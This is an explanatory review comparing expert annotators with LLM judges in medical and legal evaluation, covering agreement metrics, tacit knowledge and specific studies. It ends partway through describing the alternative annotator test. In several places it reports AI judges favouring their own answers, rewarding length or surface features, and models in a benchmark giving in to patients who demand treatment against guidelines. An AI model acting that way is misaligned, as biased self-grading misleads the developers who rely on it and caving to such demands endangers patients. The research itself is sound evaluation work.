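# What expert annotators contribute that automated judges lose: evidence from medicine, law and software

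## Expert labels, automated judges and how the two are compared

An expert annotator is a person with professional training in a field, such as a physician, a lawyer or a software engineer, who scores, compares or comments on what AI models write in that field. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that a developer has prompted or trained to score or compare the outputs of AI models. Developers often pay experts for a limited number of labels, check a judge against those labels, and then use the judge to grade everything else.

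Researchers use automated judges mostly because of the number of verdicts needed. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys write 413 questions about US law, spending about four attorney-hours on each, and put them to thirteen language models. Each answer needed verdicts on about nine separate points, and one LLM judge, GPT-5.4, gave all of the roughly 50,000 verdicts.

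An automated judge can agree with experts on most answers and still get wrong the few that depend on professional training. To check for this, readers need to know what the experts recorded, what information the judge was given, and how the researchers measured agreement.

### How an expert label comes about

The shortest label an expert can give is a choice between two answers. In *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, 35 attorney editors made such choices. The attorneys wrote their own questions, modelled on their daily work. For each question, they saw two answers side by side, in shuffled order and with the systems' names hidden, and recorded which they preferred or that they had no preference.

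A preference label can capture a verdict that rests on experience, because an expert can prefer an answer without being able to say why. It records almost nothing else, so a developer can't tell from it whether the losing answer misstated the law or was merely too long. Chen and colleagues could see the difference only because the attorneys also rated each answer separately on soundness, completeness, usefulness and a few other qualities. On legal questions, the attorneys preferred the Thomson system, which had legal databases that its rivals lacked, in 54 to 64% of comparisons with each of five rivals. In the separate ratings, that lead came from completeness and usefulness, where Thomson scored roughly 5 to 10 points higher out of 100. Legal soundness scores barely differed, and Thomson's was slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone with only the preference labels could easily have read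 them as a verdict on legal accuracy.

A score, say from 1 to 5, records how good the expert found an answer and makes it possible to compare answers that nobody saw side by side. But it combines every consideration into one number, and two experts can both give a 3 for unrelated reasons.

When experts write grading criteria, they do much of the thinking in advance. For each question in *Legal Research Bench*, attorneys listed what a correct answer must contain, 9.4 items on average, and a grader marks each item as met or not met. An answer passes only if it meets every item and its cited sources pass a check. Such a list, called a rubric, preserves the experts' knowledge of what an answer needs, but it works badly for anything they didn't think of. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), a paper on automated marking, points out that experienced teachers may apply implicit criteria before or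 alongside the official marking scheme. A rubric leaves those criteria out because the grader marks only the listed items.

A written rationale, the reason an expert gives for a label, carries the most information. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts tested a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. One expert objected that the system had missed that two states were mutually exclusive. A developer can act on that fact about the field, which a slightly lower score would not have conveyed. However, rationales cover only what the expert happened to look at. When the system gave full citations, one expert in ten deliberately checked them, while others found wrong ones by accident.

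Expert labels also take a lot of work to produce. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for twelve weeks in summer 2025 as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. The team asked teaching consultants to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a justification. The consultants found this too tedious, and the developers took over the scoring. Some expert knowledge can therefore be lost before an automated judge is used.

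Researchers use many labels in benchmarks to rank models. They use others in training, commonly through a reward model, which learns from preference labels to predict which of two outputs a rater would prefer. Its predictions then guide the language model's training, but it has to extrapolate to anything the labels left out. Chen and colleagues found that, on open-ended tasks from several fields, reward models' scores tracked true quality so weakly that choosing answers by score was close to choosing at random. Researchers also set aside some expert labels to check LLM judges, which is the use that matters most in what follows.

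### What an LLM judge reads and returns

To use an automated judge, a developer gives a language model a prompt containing an instruction, the user's question and the answer or answers to grade. The prompt may also include a rubric or an expert's reference answer, often called a gold answer. The model writes a response, and a program extracts the verdict: a letter for the better answer, a number, or "met" or "not met" for each criterion. Many developers also ask for an explanation.

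Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 language models as judges on 20 datasets of human labels. They gave the models the human annotators' instructions, where available, and told them to answer with one of the permitted labels and no explanation. If a model answered any other way, the researchers replaced its answer with a random label. On a set of medical safety questions, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels no better than chance. But many models had responded to medical items with explanations instead of a label, so a poor score there partly reflects a failure to follow the answer format.

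The most important choice is whether to give the judge a reference answer. Without one, any knowledge of medicine or law has to come from the judge model. Chen and colleagues describe a judge that relies heavily on the reference. An expert's gold answer separates the information an answer must contain from information that is only helpful. The judge turns the required information into criteria and checks how many the answer being graded covers (recall). It also breaks that answer into claims and checks how many the gold answer supports (precision). The combined score had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings of four legal experts, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one overall score.

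That is a large gain, but a judge given the gold answer needs little legal knowledge. An expert has already supplied that knowledge in the answer, so the judge only has to determine whether two texts make the same point.

An automated judge can also miss things because of the form in which it receives the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a research review, found that nearly all studies until then used text-only judges. Such a judge grades a user interface from a text description of the screen, while a human expert looks at the screen itself.

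The explanations that automated judges give for their scores should be treated with some caution. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, report that judges write sophisticated critiques but anchor their scores on surface features. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which judges applied their own interpretation of a criterion, such as fluency or relevance, instead of the definition in the prompt. A judge can therefore name the right criterion and apply another. Agreement among several judges is also weak evidence that their scores are right, since they may share the same surface habits. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that a judge that had not been calibrated to experts fell far short of the expert consensus on every measure, and that repeatedly rewriting its prompt did not close the gap.

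### Three kinds of expert knowledge

The idea of tacit judgment comes from Michael Polanyi, who trained as a physician, worked as a chemist and then became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that people know things they cannot tell, and explains this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. A doctor who recognises a disease attends to the patient's condition as a whole and relies on many small signs, some of which the doctor could not list. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks, but in Polanyi's view that knowledge is useless until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside. *Tacit knowledge* (2009) recounts another of his examples, a trainee physician who has to learn to "read" an X-ray.

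Polanyi also describes an experiment that suggests a way to test for tacit judgment. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon learned to anticipate the shock, but when asked which syllables preceded it, they named the wrong ones. For expert annotators, a similar result would be labels that hold up (colleagues agree with them, say, or the patient's later course confirms them) even though the written reasons would not lead a competent outsider to the same labels.

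Much of what experts leave unsaid is less mysterious. The sociologist Harry Collins separates knowledge that merely happens to be unwritten from knowledge that is hard to write down at all. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls the former relational: it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone keeps a secret, or doesn't realise that the listener lacks a piece of information, and a good question would bring it out. Collective knowledge, by contrast, belongs to the shared life of a group, and Collins sees no way to spell it out "as far as we can foresee". His example is a master baker. A machine can take over a great deal of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable. (Collins has a further category, somatic knowledge, for skills that depend on the human body, such as riding a bicycle. It matters less for grading text.)

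The physician Stephen Henry applied these categories to the clinic. A doctor who is running late may not notice that a patient is annoyed. This knowledge is relational, because the patient could have told the doctor. By contrast, a doctor can use a written procedure for diagnosing a rash only if they can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn and know when the procedure applies. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* also reports on interviews in which doctors and patients commented on video recordings of their own appointments. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, meaning things people had not noticed at the time. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to put expert knowledge into a rubric, but the method favours the result because interviews can only reveal what people manage to say.

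Machines could still acquire knowledge that is hard to write down. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, argues that Collins confuses a person's knowledge with the task itself. If a robot can balance a bicycle by following a formula, Collins counts the human rider's skill as less tacit, although nothing about the rider has changed. The objection seems right as philosophy, but for automated judging the task is what matters, because a developer wants to know whether the judge reaches the expert's verdict, however it gets there. A model trained on a vast amount of professional writing may have learned from examples what no professional ever stated as a rule. Collins wrote before such models existed, and his concept of collective knowledge is best read here as a prediction, possibly wrong, about where automated judges will struggle.

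Knowing what is missing is easier to define. An omission is something an output should contain but doesn't, and a commission is something false or wrong that it does contain. For example, a legal memo may describe a statute correctly and cite real cases but leave out a later decision that changed the rule. A reader who checks it sentence by sentence may find nothing false. Only someone who already knows that the later decision belongs there will notice the omission. Drozdov and colleagues note that a single missing authority can make an otherwise plausible answer unusable. Researchers can test for this knowledge by deleting one necessary fact from a sound answer and seeing who notices.

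A domain norm is a standard of good work that members of a profession or project share, often without writing it down. Suppose a programmer submits a code change that works and passes every test, but adds a new software library for something the project has always done with its own tools. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, may well reject it. To test for a norm, researchers need cases where a capable outsider and an insider would disagree. They can then state the norm in the automated judge's prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

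The categories overlap in practice. Professional norms partly determine what a legal memo must mention, and an experienced lawyer may sense that something is missing before being able to name it. A study can still separate the categories by varying the content of the answer, the instructions to the judge, or the reasons the experts supply.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which expert and judge give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Consider an invented case in which both grade the same 100 answers:

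| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Expert rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, or 85%. But both accept most answers, so they would often agree by chance. If each assigned verdicts at random, at the same overall rates, both would accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the answers and both would reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%.

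Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If a judge and an expert agree on 85 of 100 answers and chance agreement is 78%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that accepted all 100 answers without reading them would agree with the expert more often, on 90%, but its kappa would be 0.

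Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with the majority vote of three attorneys on 341 rubric items and found 87.4% agreement, hardly more than in the invented case. Kappa was higher, however, at 0.715, because the attorneys had marked about a third of the items as failed, which left much less room for agreement by chance.

The same study compared the attorneys with one another and got a lower kappa, 0.644. A majority vote is easier to match than a single attorney because it evens out individual errors, so the lower figure does not show that the judge grades better than an attorney. Some baseline of this kind is still necessary, because experts disagree among themselves and no judge can match all of them.

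Neither measure shows which way the judge errs. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the judge flags as faulty. In the invented case, taking the expert's verdict as the truth, it is 10 out of 90, or 11%. The judge also passes 5 of the 10 faulty answers, so it misses half of the faults despite 85% agreement with the expert. Error rates also depend on the denominator. For GPT-5.4, Drozdov and colleagues report a false-positive figure of 5.6%, which counts items that the judge passed and the attorneys failed as a share of all 341 items. As a share of the items the attorneys failed, it is about 17%.

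Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, so their false-alarm rate depends on the threshold that separates acceptable outputs from faulty ones. AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen faulty output as worse than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Ten faulty and 90 sound answers make 900 such pairs. If the judge orders 720 of them correctly and there are no ties, its AUC is 0.8. Random guessing would give 0.5. A good AUC shows that the judge can tell the two groups apart, but a developer can still pick a bad threshold and let most of the faults through.

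All of these measures use the expert's label as the standard. Bavaresco and colleagues caution that humans and models may agree because they share a bias, in which case high agreement is weak evidence of quality. Real-world outcomes, or faults that researchers planted themselves, provide a check that doesn't depend on the expert's label.

### What a comparison can show

For any piece of expert knowledge, a comparison can have three outcomes. The judge may reproduce the knowledge from the question and answer alone. It may do so only after an expert has written the knowledge down, for instance in a rubric or a reference answer. Or it may fail even then. If writing the knowledge down is enough, a developer needs the expert only once per question, however many models answer it. Otherwise an expert has to read each answer, because the judge's score won't reflect that knowledge.

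Each finding applies to particular judges at a particular date. Bavaresco and colleagues found that graded scores from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tracked those of non-experts more closely than those of experts. They speculated that non-experts rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. The 2026 judges in *Legal Research Bench* agreed with attorneys much more closely, but they worked from rubrics that attorneys had written. The two results therefore don't show that newer judges have acquired the experts' knowledge, since they may only be good at using it when a rubric supplies it.

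Researchers have several ways to tell these possibilities apart.

| Study design | What researchers do | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side scoring | Have experts and a judge grade the same outputs | How often verdicts match, and on which tasks they don't | Why they differ; a rare but serious fault hardly moves the average |
| Planted errors | Insert a false statement into a sound output, or delete a necessary fact | Whether the judge notices a known fault, with omissions and commissions counted separately | How common such faults are in real outputs |
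| Comparison of reasons | Collect explanations from both sides | Matching verdicts that rest on different grounds | Tacit judgment, and whether the judge's stated reason produced its score |
| Rubric experiments | Run the judge with and without expert-written criteria | Whether writing the knowledge down closes the gap | Anything the experts did not write |
| Studies of expert disagreement | Have several experts label the same outputs | How much agreement one can reasonably ask of a judge | Which expert is right |
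| Audits of monitoring and training | Follow a judge's verdicts into a working monitor or a trained model | Whether a loss has consequences, and whether anyone would notice | Often, which piece of knowledge went missing |

Comparing expert and judge scores on the same outputs is the natural first step, but it can't distinguish a judge that lacks a norm from one that would apply the norm if it were stated. To tell them apart, the same judge model has to score those outputs again with a rubric that states the norm.

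## Medicine: clinicians and judges scoring the same answers

Many American physicians look up clinical questions in OpenEvidence, an AI tool built for that purpose. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that physicians had asked it during one week in June 2026 and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Then 149 practising physicians compared the answers in pairs, with the systems' names hidden. Each physician got questions from their own specialty and recorded which answer was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

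The three general-purpose models also served as judges. They received the same pairs of answers and the same five questions, but no rubric or reference answer.

### Agreement on the winner, not on the rest

The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five qualities. On accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. The automated judges also generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but they ranked the other systems differently.

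Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four systems gives 0.67. On average, tau with the physicians' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. If the average covers the five qualities, with six pairs of systems for each, Gemini put 22 of the 30 pairs in the physicians' order, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 only 12. Combining the three judges didn't help, as the ensemble scored −0.067, which would be 14 of the 30 pairs.

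GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much higher than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and usefulness. This self-preference explains much of its poor score, since the physicians had ranked GPT-5.5 last on every quality, but it doesn't explain all of it. Moving one system from last place to first in all five rankings would reverse 15 pairs. GPT-5.5 reversed 18, so it must also have disagreed with the physicians about the other systems.

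The low taus somewhat overstate how much the judges disagreed with the physicians. The physicians scored Claude and Gemini almost the same on accuracy (their margins were −1.5 and −2.1 points), and swapping two nearly equal models lowers a judge's tau as much as ranking a clearly worse model above a better one.

The judges reported larger margins between systems than the physicians did. The researchers also call this overconfidence, but it may have little to do with confidence. The physicians' preferences differed, so they partly cancelled out in the average, while a single model applies much the same preferences to every pair. The judges' prompt also reserved ties for truly indistinguishable answers, which would push any rater towards picking a winner.

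Individual physicians often disagreed with each other. When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step on the five-point scale about 75% of the time. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for ease of checking. A ranking based on more than a thousand comparisons is more stable, so it is a fairer standard for assessing a judge than any one physician's ratings.

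Judges and physicians agreed most about completeness, and both tended to rate the longer answer as more complete. Physicians put GPT-5.5 29 points ahead on completeness when its answer was the longer of the two and 41 points behind when it was the shorter. Longer answers often do contain more of what a doctor needs, but a judge could match the physicians here by favoring the longer answer, without knowing what a complete answer should contain.

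The physicians' ranking also depends on how the researchers obtained it. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the respondents, although the researchers are not affiliated with the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Another study published in June 2026, by Vishwanath and colleagues, found general-purpose models ahead of specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical qualities. Feng and colleagues point out that this study used different questions and only twelve physicians, all from one institution, who scored each answer separately. A judge that disagreed with one of these groups of physicians might have agreed with the other.

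### Narrow questions, close agreement

Judges agree much more closely with clinicians when the question is narrower. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models acting as emergency doctors would give in to patients who demand treatment that guidelines advise against. The simulated patients asked for a CT scan for a migraine, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for simple back pain, and kept pressing for ten exchanges. Three judges (GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) sorted each conversation into one of four categories by majority vote. Two physicians independently labelled 95 of the conversations.

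The panel's kappa on whether the "doctor" gave in was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. The physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.936. This agreement is nearly perfect, even though the judges were small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025. But the researchers had already settled the medical question by choosing treatments that published guidelines rule out, so the judges only had to decide whether the "doctor" agreed to provide them.

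The panel did worse on the "avoidance" category, which covers dodging the request or giving no clear guidance. One physician applied this label to 5 of the 95 conversations and the other to 10, but the panel never used it. The panel classified 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with 47 and 42 for the physicians, so it probably counted most of the evasions as good refusals. A developer who relied on the panel would have concluded that the models never dodged a patient's request.

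The voting rule was part of the cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the avoidance label for 7 conversations, a count between the two physicians' totals, but the other two judges never used it and outvoted Gemini every time. Developers often combine judges to cancel out their individual quirks, but here the vote removed a clinical distinction that one judge had made.

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on less tidy material, 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients at two Mayo Clinic sites and an AI assistant that answers questions about surgery and recovery. The exchanges took place between March and August 2026. At least two physicians reviewed each one and settled any disagreement by discussion. They decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly, which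 gives four possible labels. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the physicians' label in 93.1% of cases (kappa 0.852).

The errors were also fairly balanced. The judge rejected 50 of the 928 responses that the physicians considered correct (5.4%) and accepted 35 of the 357 that they considered incorrect (9.8%). Overall, the judge was slightly stricter than the physicians, even though it ran on the same model as the assistant, which might have made it too lenient.

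This judge had far more help than the ones that compared OpenEvidence with its rivals. Its prompt turned the physicians' review procedure into a series of decisions, with worked examples and rules for borderline cases such as wound problems or questions about cost. It also contained passages from the clinic's approved guidance. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then left it unchanged for the real patients. The result is good evidence that a judge can apply clinical standards that experts have spelled out, but little evidence of how the same model would do without those standards.

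Collaco and colleagues also cite two studies from 2025 in which automated judges graded summaries of clinical records. Croxford and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.818 between the best judge and human evaluators. This is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than between raters, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Grolleau and colleagues reported a kappa of about 0.81 between a panel of judges and a panel of physicians. Summaries suit automated judges well because a judge can compare a summary with the record it came from.

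Agreement is lower for MedHELM (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers a much wider range of medical tasks. A panel of automated judges rated answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The panel's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. By this measure the panel did as well as another clinician would have, but both figures are modest, so a judge can agree with clinicians as well as they agree with each other and still disagree with them about many individual answers.

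*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with higher numbers. In this benchmark from Amazon, a model acts as a health assistant for a simulated patient and can book appointments or handle prescriptions. A panel of judges scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including clinical safety and triage. The panel's "adjacent agreement" with licensed clinicians was 79 to 93%, which equalled or exceeded the clinicians' agreement with one another.

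Adjacent agreement normally means that two scores differ by no more than one point. This is easy to achieve when most scores fall close together. Two raters who give only 4s and 5s, for example, will agree 100% of the time by this measure. The physicians who compared OpenEvidence with its rivals were within one step of each other about three-quarters of the time on ease of checking, but their kappa was only 0.09. So the figures from *PatientAgentBench* support the claim that the judges did about as well as clinicians, but they aren't comparable with the kappas from the other studies.

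### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

An overall figure can hide large differences between criteria. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) looked at eleven criteria separately in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions of the kind they might ask a clinician, and five language models and a local clinician answered them. Six Rwandan general practitioners with three to five years of experience scored a sample of 524 answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of local context.

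Five models from 2025 judged the same answers: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's medical model MedGemma and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. They received the full rubric and four examples of human scores. The researchers considered a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with 95% probability.

Claude met this standard on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma on three and the others on two or fewer. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, while Gemini was too lenient on eight. Combining the judges with equal weights produced equivalence on only one criterion. The best weighted combination achieved it on five, but the researchers had chosen its weights to match the clinicians' scores, so it might match them less well on new answers.

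A judge that scored every answer exactly one point below the clinicians would fail this equivalence test, even though it ranked the answers in the same order and a developer could easily correct it. But another judge could pass by matching the clinicians' average score while disagreeing about which answers were bad, so agreement on individual answers is worth checking separately. Williams and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The judges agreed with one another more than with the clinicians, so adding more of them would mostly have repeated the same judgments.

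All five judges failed on demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment by age, sex, ethnicity or social position. They gave practically every answer a perfect score, whereas the clinicians scored some answers lower. The judges may be unable to detect bias against Rwandan patients, but the clinicians also disagreed with one another on this criterion, and the scores alone don't show what they were objecting to. General ignorance of Rwanda isn't a sufficient explanation, because the judges did not fail in this way on understanding of local context, a related criterion.

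All the judges except GPT-5 were also more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, and most favoured long answers. For each standard unit of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini, even though the prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the scores. The judges were not more lenient than the clinicians about the omission of important information, but scoring a criterion called "omission" is easier than noticing a fact that someone has deliberately removed.

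The researchers also had 108 of the answers judged in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, instead of English. MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' than they had been in English, and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, while Claude's hardly changed and GPT-OSS's moved closer. A Kinyarwanda verdict from Claude, the most expensive automated judge, cost about 12 cents, compared with $9.17 for a clinician's evaluation.

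Williams and colleagues think the judges mainly lacked contextual clinical knowledge, and that a prompt with Rwandan guidelines and facts about local diseases might have narrowed the gap. They deliberately left these out to see how the models perform without much preparation. Their study therefore leaves open whether the clinicians were using knowledge that anyone could have written into the prompt or a kind of judgment that is harder to pass on.

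### When the judge has the right answer

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) found that giving the judge the correct diagnosis can be a surprisingly ineffective substitute for medical knowledge. The researchers prepared five versions of each of 40 rare-disease cases, most of them with important clues removed. Physicians scored the models' reasoning and diagnoses on seven dimensions, and the researchers collected 142 outputs that the physicians had marked as clear failures.

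Four automated judges scored the failures. Each could see the case, the scoring rubric, the model's full output and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o mini still gave 47.9% of the failures a passing score. Two small general-purpose models passed 56.7% and 88.7%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model trained for medicine, passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score.

In one case, HuatuoGPT-o1's explanation was fluent and included the right clues, signs of pyloric atresia (a blockage at the outlet of the stomach), but its final answer was duodenal atresia (a blockage in the first part of the intestine). The judges gave the diagnosis full marks, while the physicians gave it zero.

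These approval rates need careful interpretation. The failures came from all seven dimensions, and knowing the correct diagnosis is less useful for spotting some of them, such as a poor discussion of the alternatives. A set containing only failures also can't show whether a judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. HuatuoGPT-o1 approved everything it scored, whereas GPT-4o mini rejected about half of the failures and may well have approved a larger share of the sound answers. All four judges were small or old by the standards of 2026, and a current model would probably detect that the final diagnosis differs from the one in its prompt.

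Harder criteria can't be scored by such a comparison. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had language models write second opinions on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Six physicians scored a sample of these opinions from 0 to 3 on criteria such as factual grounding, management and safety. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, and the researchers used an automated search to find the best extra instruction for each criterion.

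The search reduced the average difference between judge and physician scores from 0.86 to 0.78 points on cases it hadn't used. The judge was off by 0.50 points on the management plan and 0.63 on factual grounding, both large improvements, but by 1.07 on safety, slightly more than before the search.

The worst result, 1.67 points, was for the quality of the final conclusion. A rater who gave every answer 1.5 without reading it could never be off by more than 1.5. The exact number shouldn't carry much weight, because the sample was small and the researchers' measure includes penalties. Still, this was the only criterion for which the judge could see the published diagnosis. The criterion also covers clarity, use of evidence and whether the conclusion expresses the right amount of doubt, none of which the diagnosis settles.

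Bokov and colleagues then used this judge to rank eight models, whose average scores differed by at most 0.57 points, less than the judge's typical error on a single score. Random errors would largely cancel out over 190 cases, but a consistent bias toward a certain style would not, and the ranking would partly reflect it. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was itself one of the eight models and came second.

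Shi and colleagues published the largest comparison by number of physicians, *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases*, in July 2026. More than 400 physicians at several centres took part. Bokov and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Collaco and colleagues add that the two sets of ratings were "directionally aligned", but that the automated ratings missed some context and clinical nuance. The same pattern appeared in the comparison of OpenEvidence with its rivals, where automated judges mostly identified the winner but got much of the remaining order wrong.

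### Why the results differ

The studies differ in the question they put to the judge and in what they gave it to work with.

| Study | Judge's task | Help given to the judge | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Did the doctor give in to the patient? | Definitions of four categories | Kappa 0.94–0.96; avoidance never reported |
| Collaco and colleagues | Was a patient's question in scope and handled properly? | Decision rules, examples, approved guidance | Kappa 0.85 |
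| Feng and colleagues | Which of two answers is better, on five qualities? | None beyond the questions | Same winner in general; tau −0.20 to 0.47 |
| Williams and colleagues | Score an answer on eleven criteria | Rubric, four scored examples | Equivalent on 0 to 4 criteria |
| Bokov and colleagues | Score a second opinion on several criteria | Rubric, tuned instructions; diagnosis for one criterion | Off by about 0.8 points on a 0–3 scale |
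| Ajmal M. and colleagues | Score outputs that physicians had failed | Rubric and correct diagnosis | Passed 48–100% of failures |

The strength of the judge model explains little here. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and smaller than any of the judges that ranked OpenEvidence and its rivals, yet it came close to the physicians at the Mayo Clinic. It had help from experts, who had already decided what counts as a good response and supplied the evidence. Judges in OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark also had expert help, since they applied specific criteria that physicians had written. When researchers asked for a general opinion about quality, the judge had to use its own standard, which often differed from the experts'.

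It also matters whether the researchers compare rankings or single answers. A judge that is too harsh on every answer will do badly when scores are compared, but it can still rank the systems correctly. Self-preference can ruin a ranking even if the judge's scores for most answers are reasonable, so it is the worse problem for a developer choosing between two models. A hospital trying to catch individual bad answers has to worry more about harshness, which will raise a great many false alarms.

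The criterion may matter even more. Judges do well when the evidence is in the text, such as whether the doctor agreed to a CT scan. They do worse when the rater needs judgment that the text doesn't supply, such as a sense of what is safe for this patient. Some criteria need both. The judges in Rwanda struggled with irrelevant content, even though it is in the text, because deciding that something is irrelevant requires knowing what the health worker needs.

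Finally, most of the studies used judge models from 2025 or earlier. The comparison on OpenEvidence's questions used mid-2026 judges, but ran them with "minimal" thinking, which leaves them little room to reason before they answer. Later models, or the same ones with more time to think, may do considerably better. Feng and colleagues have released all their questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can run a new judge on the same pairs and compare it with the same physicians.

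### Who is right when they disagree

Counting every disagreement as the judge's error can be misleading. Collaco and colleagues reviewed the judge's explanations for rejecting the 50 responses that the Mayo Clinic physicians had accepted. In half of the cases, the reason given was that the assistant gave relevant information but did not answer the precise question, for example about timing or technique. In another ten, the reason was that the assistant gave a generic emergency response instead of addressing the patient's concern.

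The physicians' own written rules counted incomplete answers and unnecessary emergency advice as faults, so the judge may have applied the rules more strictly than the physicians did. Perhaps the physicians overlooked these faults, and the judge was right. Or perhaps they had an unwritten sense of when an imperfect answer is good enough for a patient. A developer would want to correct the physicians in the first case and the judge in the second, but can't tell from the labels which case it is.

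Clinicians have biases too. In the Rwandan study, clinicians' odds of giving an answer a higher score were 2.65 times as high when a fellow clinician had written it. This was a stronger preference than any judge showed for answers from its own model family, among the judges for which the researchers give a figure. The clinicians' answers may have been better in ways that the judges missed. If they weren't, clinician bias explains some of the disagreement with the judges. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right, because medicine often lacks an agreed definition of the correct answer.

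Agreement is just as hard to interpret. An expert and a judge can both mark an answer incomplete for different omissions, or both miss the same mistake. In the Mayo Clinic study, the physicians and the judge both accepted 878 responses, and any that contained an error neither noticed still counted as agreement.

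## Law: lawyers and judges grading the same work

Much of the evidence on automated judges in law comes from exams. Exams suit researchers because a professor or examiner has usually already written a model answer that both lawyers and automated judges can grade against. Automated judges do well with a model answer, and some agree with a group of lawyers better than one of the lawyers in the group does. A lawyer who reviews a memo or a contract has no model answer, so it matters how much of this success depends on having one.

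### Swiss law exams and the alternative annotator test

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 340 exams set by the University of Zurich's law faculty between 2016 and 2023, with the professors' model answers. Language models answered the open questions. Three Swiss legal experts, who each had or were working towards a doctorate in law, then scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Each expert spent about ten hours scoring, or 12 minutes per answer.

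The experts broadly agreed about which answers were better (their scores had an average correlation of 0.70) but agreed less about the exact score each answer deserved (their weighted kappa was 0.49). Two experts' scores for the same answer differed by almost two points on average.

The automated judge consisted of three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. Each scored the answer separately and the lowest score counted. To decide whether this judge could stand in for an expert, Fan and colleagues used the "alternative annotator test", which Calderon, Reichart and Dror had proposed in 2025. It works as follows:

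1. Leave out one of the three experts.
2. For each answer, take the average of the other two experts' marks.
3. See whether the automated judge or the left-out expert is closer to that average. Whoever is closer wins that answer.
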